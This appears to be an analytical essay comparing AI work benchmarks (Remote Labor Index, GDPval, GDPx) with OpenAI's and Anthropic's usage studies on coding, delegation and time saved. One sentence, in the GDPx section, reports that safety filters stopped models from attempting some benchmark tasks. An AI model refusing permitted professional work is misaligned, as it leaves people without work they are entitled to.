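The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, found much weaker AI performance than GDPval had a month earlier. It used complete freelance projects, many in design, animation and audio, and evaluators judged whether a client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The gap comes partly from the type of work and partly from the standard, since a client who needs a working animation can't use one that is only mostly right. Both results are now over a year old and agents have improved a great deal since, so the contrast shows more about how the choice of tasks affects results than about what current models can do.

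Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to how OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models earn a high return, so they think it is a mistake to base a benchmark on shares of GDP or O*NET occupations. Their own benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. They also call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models because OpenAI designed it before agents were widely used.

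Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard of SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, which has 206 tasks, with a score of 12.0, and GPT-6 Astra has 9.6. Almost every model scores zero in finance and law. These scores are far below GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval because Kan and colleagues set out to find tasks that the best models usually fail. Safety filters also lowered some scores by stopping models from attempting certain tasks.

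Their criticism is persuasive if the aim is to tell the best models apart or to guess where AI companies will earn the most, but it is weaker against GDPval's original purpose. A study of how AI could affect work across the economy has to include order clerks, property managers and social workers, even if most of their tasks don't need a frontier model.

### From tasks to jobs

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that a job usually involves "more than just a collection of tasks" that someone could list. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* made the same point. Patwardhan and colleagues warn against using the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and do not intend the results to inform decisions on hiring, firing or pay.

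Suppose assignments like GDPval's take up 30% of an accountant's 40-hour week. GPT-5's 1.12-fold speed gain would free a little over an hour, and a twofold gain, roughly what the formula gives for GPT-5.5, would free six. Six hours is a big change for the accountant, but it doesn't determine how many accountants the firm employs. The firm may need just as many if cheaper audits bring in more clients, or eventually fewer if the amount of work is fixed.

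The score would be more useful for forecasting if it at least predicted where people adopt the models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December study by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examined this using ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans. Weekly requests to frontier models per active user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

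Mokski and Sarkar compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. The share of requests going to frontier models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. They concluded that benchmarks may help forecast use but miss many things that influence it.

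Even that may overstate the relationship, because there are only 19 departments. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship at all. The study also measures requests, not employment, and a department that sends three times as many requests could be cutting staff, hiring or just finishing its reports sooner.

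## Why do OpenAI's findings differ from Anthropic's Economic Index?

On 15 September 2025, the day the usage paper came out, Anthropic published a new edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use its Claude models for. The two publications seemed to disagree. Coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but 36% of Claude use (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic also found that users were delegating more whole tasks to Claude, while on ChatGPT questions were growing faster than requests for finished output.

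Much of the disagreement comes from what each company counted. The rest of the gap on coding probably comes from people choosing Claude for coding, although the evidence is indirect.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic's researchers use Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system in which Claude summarises conversations so that no person has to read them. Claude notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. Software converts these notes into lists of numbers that are closer together for similar topics, and uses them to group the conversations. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any whose summary still contains private information.

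To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It may be less accurate on real conversations, which wander more than artificial ones.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched a million conversations to O*NET tasks for the first edition of the Index. O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, so Claude sorts each conversation under a broad heading, then under narrower ones, until it reaches a single task. A chat about a crashing website might be matched to a web developer's task, which belongs to the "computer and mathematical" occupations, even if the user isn't a web developer. Handa and colleagues note that some nutrition questions come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals.

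*Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, argues that these tasks are specific to occupations, which hides what AI does across occupations. Its researchers labeled each conversation with every O*NET work activity that applied. OpenAI also used work activities in the usage paper. If a sales manager asks for help with a spreadsheet macro, Anthropic's method may count it under computer occupations, while OpenAI's may count it as "Working with Computers", an activity found in many jobs.

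Handa and colleagues also sorted conversations by how people worked with Claude:

| Pattern | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Formatting a document in one go | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Fixing a program as the user reports each new error | Automation |
| Task iteration | Drafting a marketing plan and revising it together | Augmentation |
| Learning | Explaining how neural networks work | Augmentation |
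| Validation | Checking the logic of the user's database query | Augmentation |

In that first edition, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% automation.

### The September 2025 edition

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Automation reached 49% and overtook augmentation for the first time. However, the team had switched to a newer Claude model to label the conversations. When they ran the older model on the same August data, automation came to 45%. Directive use still rose, but automation's lead over augmentation may depend on which model did the labelling.

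Appel and colleagues also looked at companies that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface (API). About 77% of this use was automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service. Some of that difference follows from the product, because when a program sends Claude a thousand invoices to sort, no person is there to discuss the answers.

The usage paper has no equivalent of the 77%, because OpenAI left API traffic out. The Decoder lists other exclusions, including users under 18, people who were logged out and those who had opted out of having their chats used for training. The two consumer samples compare like this:

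| | ChatGPT usage paper | Economic Index |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Free, Plus and Pro | Free and Pro |
| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 |
| Unit | Message | Conversation |
| Included in the total | All sampled messages | Conversations that match a job task |
| Coding | 4.2% | 36% |
| Requests for output | Doing: 40%, falling | Directive: 39%, rising |

### Different totals

David Deming, the usage paper's Harvard author, has pointed out that Anthropic classifies only conversations that map to job tasks, while OpenAI classifies everything. Restricting OpenAI's data to work messages reverses the order of Asking and Doing. Asking leads by 49% to 40% across all messages, but among work messages, according to the figures in *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not*, Doing leads by 56% to 35%.

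The growth of personal use also lowered Doing's share of messages over time, because Doing makes up only about a third of non-work messages. If Doing's shares of work and non-work messages had both stayed constant, the fall in work's share of all messages from 47% to 27% would still have lowered Doing's overall share by four or five percentage points.

Deming's explanation needs qualifying because Anthropic's filter keeps anything that resembles a job task, including the meal planner's nutrition question. Anthropic's total therefore covers a narrower range of uses than OpenAI's, but a much broader one than paid work.

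Coding's measured share also depends on which conversations are counted and how they are categorized. When Tamkin and colleagues grouped conversations by topic, coding made up 15–25% of each dataset they compared. Shortly afterwards, Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of Claude.ai conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, which cover more than programming. They had tried to exclude conversations unrelated to any job.

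OpenAI's closest equivalent is Technical Help, which includes programming, calculations and data analysis. It made up just over 10% of ChatGPT work messages in July 2025. Comparing Anthropic's 36% with that figure instead of 4.2% reduces the gap from almost ninefold to less than fourfold. The categories still don't match exactly, but they are much closer than those compared in the headlines.

### Asking isn't augmentation

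OpenAI's "Doing" category also differs from Anthropic's "automation" category. Drafting and revising a marketing plan is Doing because the user wants a document, but Anthropic counts it as augmentation because the user and Claude work on it together. If users start accepting the first draft, Anthropic will record more automation, while OpenAI will still classify the work as Doing.

Counting messages can even make the Doing share and the directive share move in opposite directions. Suppose that five of 10 conversations consist of a single question, and the other five each produce a draft after three messages. Doing accounts for 15 of the 20 messages, or 75%. If users make the same requests of a better model that gets every draft right the first time, Doing falls to five of 10 messages, or 50%, while directive conversations rise from none to half.

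Appel and colleagues found that directive use had grown mainly at the expense of task iteration and learning, which partly fits this example. ChatGPT users may also have come to need fewer messages per draft, but that is conjecture. The ChatGPT trend was modest anyway. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* reports only slight evidence of growth in Asking, and clearer growth in Expressing.

Automation can also be hard to distinguish from augmentation. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) gives editing an email and then making it more casual as an example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation. The first edition counted revising a marketing plan, a similar task, as augmentation.

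### Do programmers prefer Claude?

Technical Help makes up 37% of work-related ChatGPT messages from people in computer-related occupations, compared with 16% in engineering and science and about 8% in other occupations.

Claude seems to have unusually many such users. Anthropic's June 2026 edition includes a survey that links about 9,700 respondents' answers to their Claude usage. Roughly 30% of the respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. The survey isn't representative of all Claude users, partly because Anthropic excluded infrequent users.

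As a rough test, suppose 30% of ChatGPT's work messages came from people in computer-related occupations and the rest from people who use Technical Help at the 8% rate. Technical Help would then make up about 17% of work messages, less than half of Claude's 36%. Claude's larger share of programmers therefore probably explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from people choosing Claude specifically for coding, perhaps while using ChatGPT for other things. Confirming that would require data on how the same people use both.

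Usage differs even among Anthropic's models. Handa and colleagues found that people used Claude 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for coding and Claude 3 Opus relatively more for creative and educational work.

Specialised coding tools may have drawn some programming away from ChatGPT. OpenAI's own Codex probably accounted for little of this in mid-2025, and competitors' tools may have mattered more. Even a year later, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

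The two companies' users also differ by gender. Women made up 12% of Anthropic's linked respondents but about half of ChatGPT's users, judging by first names. After adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. If half of the respondents had been women, the average share would have been about three points lower, so gender can explain only a little of the difference in delegation.

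### The 2026 editions

The rise in automation on Claude.ai did not last. In the January 2026 edition, which used data from November 2025, Anthropic reported that augmentation was back to just over half of conversations. API use remained mostly automated.

By June, the bigger difference was between chat and agents. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, its agent for general office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, compared with a single prompt in Claude Code.

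OpenAI's data show a similar pattern, and the two companies' results on delegation now largely agree. Johnston and colleagues found that people mostly give Codex work to carry out, and they contrast this with ChatGPT, where Asking is common. In June 2026, Codex generated 16.5% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output for users on personal plans and 63.3% for those on business plans, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process.

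OpenAI has also published data on the company accounts that the usage paper left out. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 973 organisations. Nearly half of active users did technical digital work in a given week, although engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of users at the average firm. These are shares of users rather than messages, so they can't be compared directly with Claude's 36%, but they show that technical work is common in the accounts missing from the 4.2% figure.

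The companies' figures for personal use still differ. Anthropic now divides conversations into work, coursework and personal use. In the June edition, personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or roughly 39% over a week if every day had equal traffic. ChatGPT's non-work share a year earlier was 73%, or about 63% without Tutoring and Teaching. The gap is large, though its exact size is uncertain because the figures have different dates and units.

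The two companies' findings are more alike on what people want from AI at work and outside it. Explanations and recommendations were the main output of 47% of personal conversations with Claude, while documents were the main output of only 6%. In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common output, at 20%. This fits OpenAI's finding that Doing is more common at work than outside it.

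The two companies' methods have also become more similar. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* compares work messages with the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation, much as Anthropic does. It also uses the job roles people gave when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, so OpenAI can tell whether a message falls within the user's own occupation or someone else's. Content alone can't show this, because a dietitian and a person planning dinner may ask similar questions.

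### Task success and time saved

The January 2026 edition added estimates of how often Claude succeeds and how much it speeds people up. For tasks that require a college education, the summary *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) gives a success rate of 66% and a 12-fold speed-up. The speed-up for high-school-level tasks was ninefold.

Anthropic's 66% success rate isn't directly comparable with the 47.6% that put Claude Opus 4.1 first on GDPval in 2025, because Anthropic estimates success from the conversation, while GDPval compares the model's work with an expert's. Claude users can also correct misunderstandings along the way, which GDPval doesn't allow.

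People also choose what to bring to Claude. Someone who gets poor floor plans from it may stop asking for them, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the model. In the March 2026 edition, according to PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. The gap remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, model, country and use case. Experienced users may have learned to give better instructions, or people who had little success may have stopped using it. GDPval avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

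The 12-fold speed-up is also hard to convert into time saved by a firm, because Anthropic can't see what people do with Claude's output after the conversation. If someone has to redo the 34% of tasks that fail, the expected time is 1/12 + 0.34, or about 42% of the original, which is a 2.4-fold speed-up. If checking also takes the same proportion of time as in GDPval, 109 minutes for a 404-minute task, the speed-up falls to about 1.4-fold. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary chats, where users check some of the output as they go and can often repair a failed answer without starting again.
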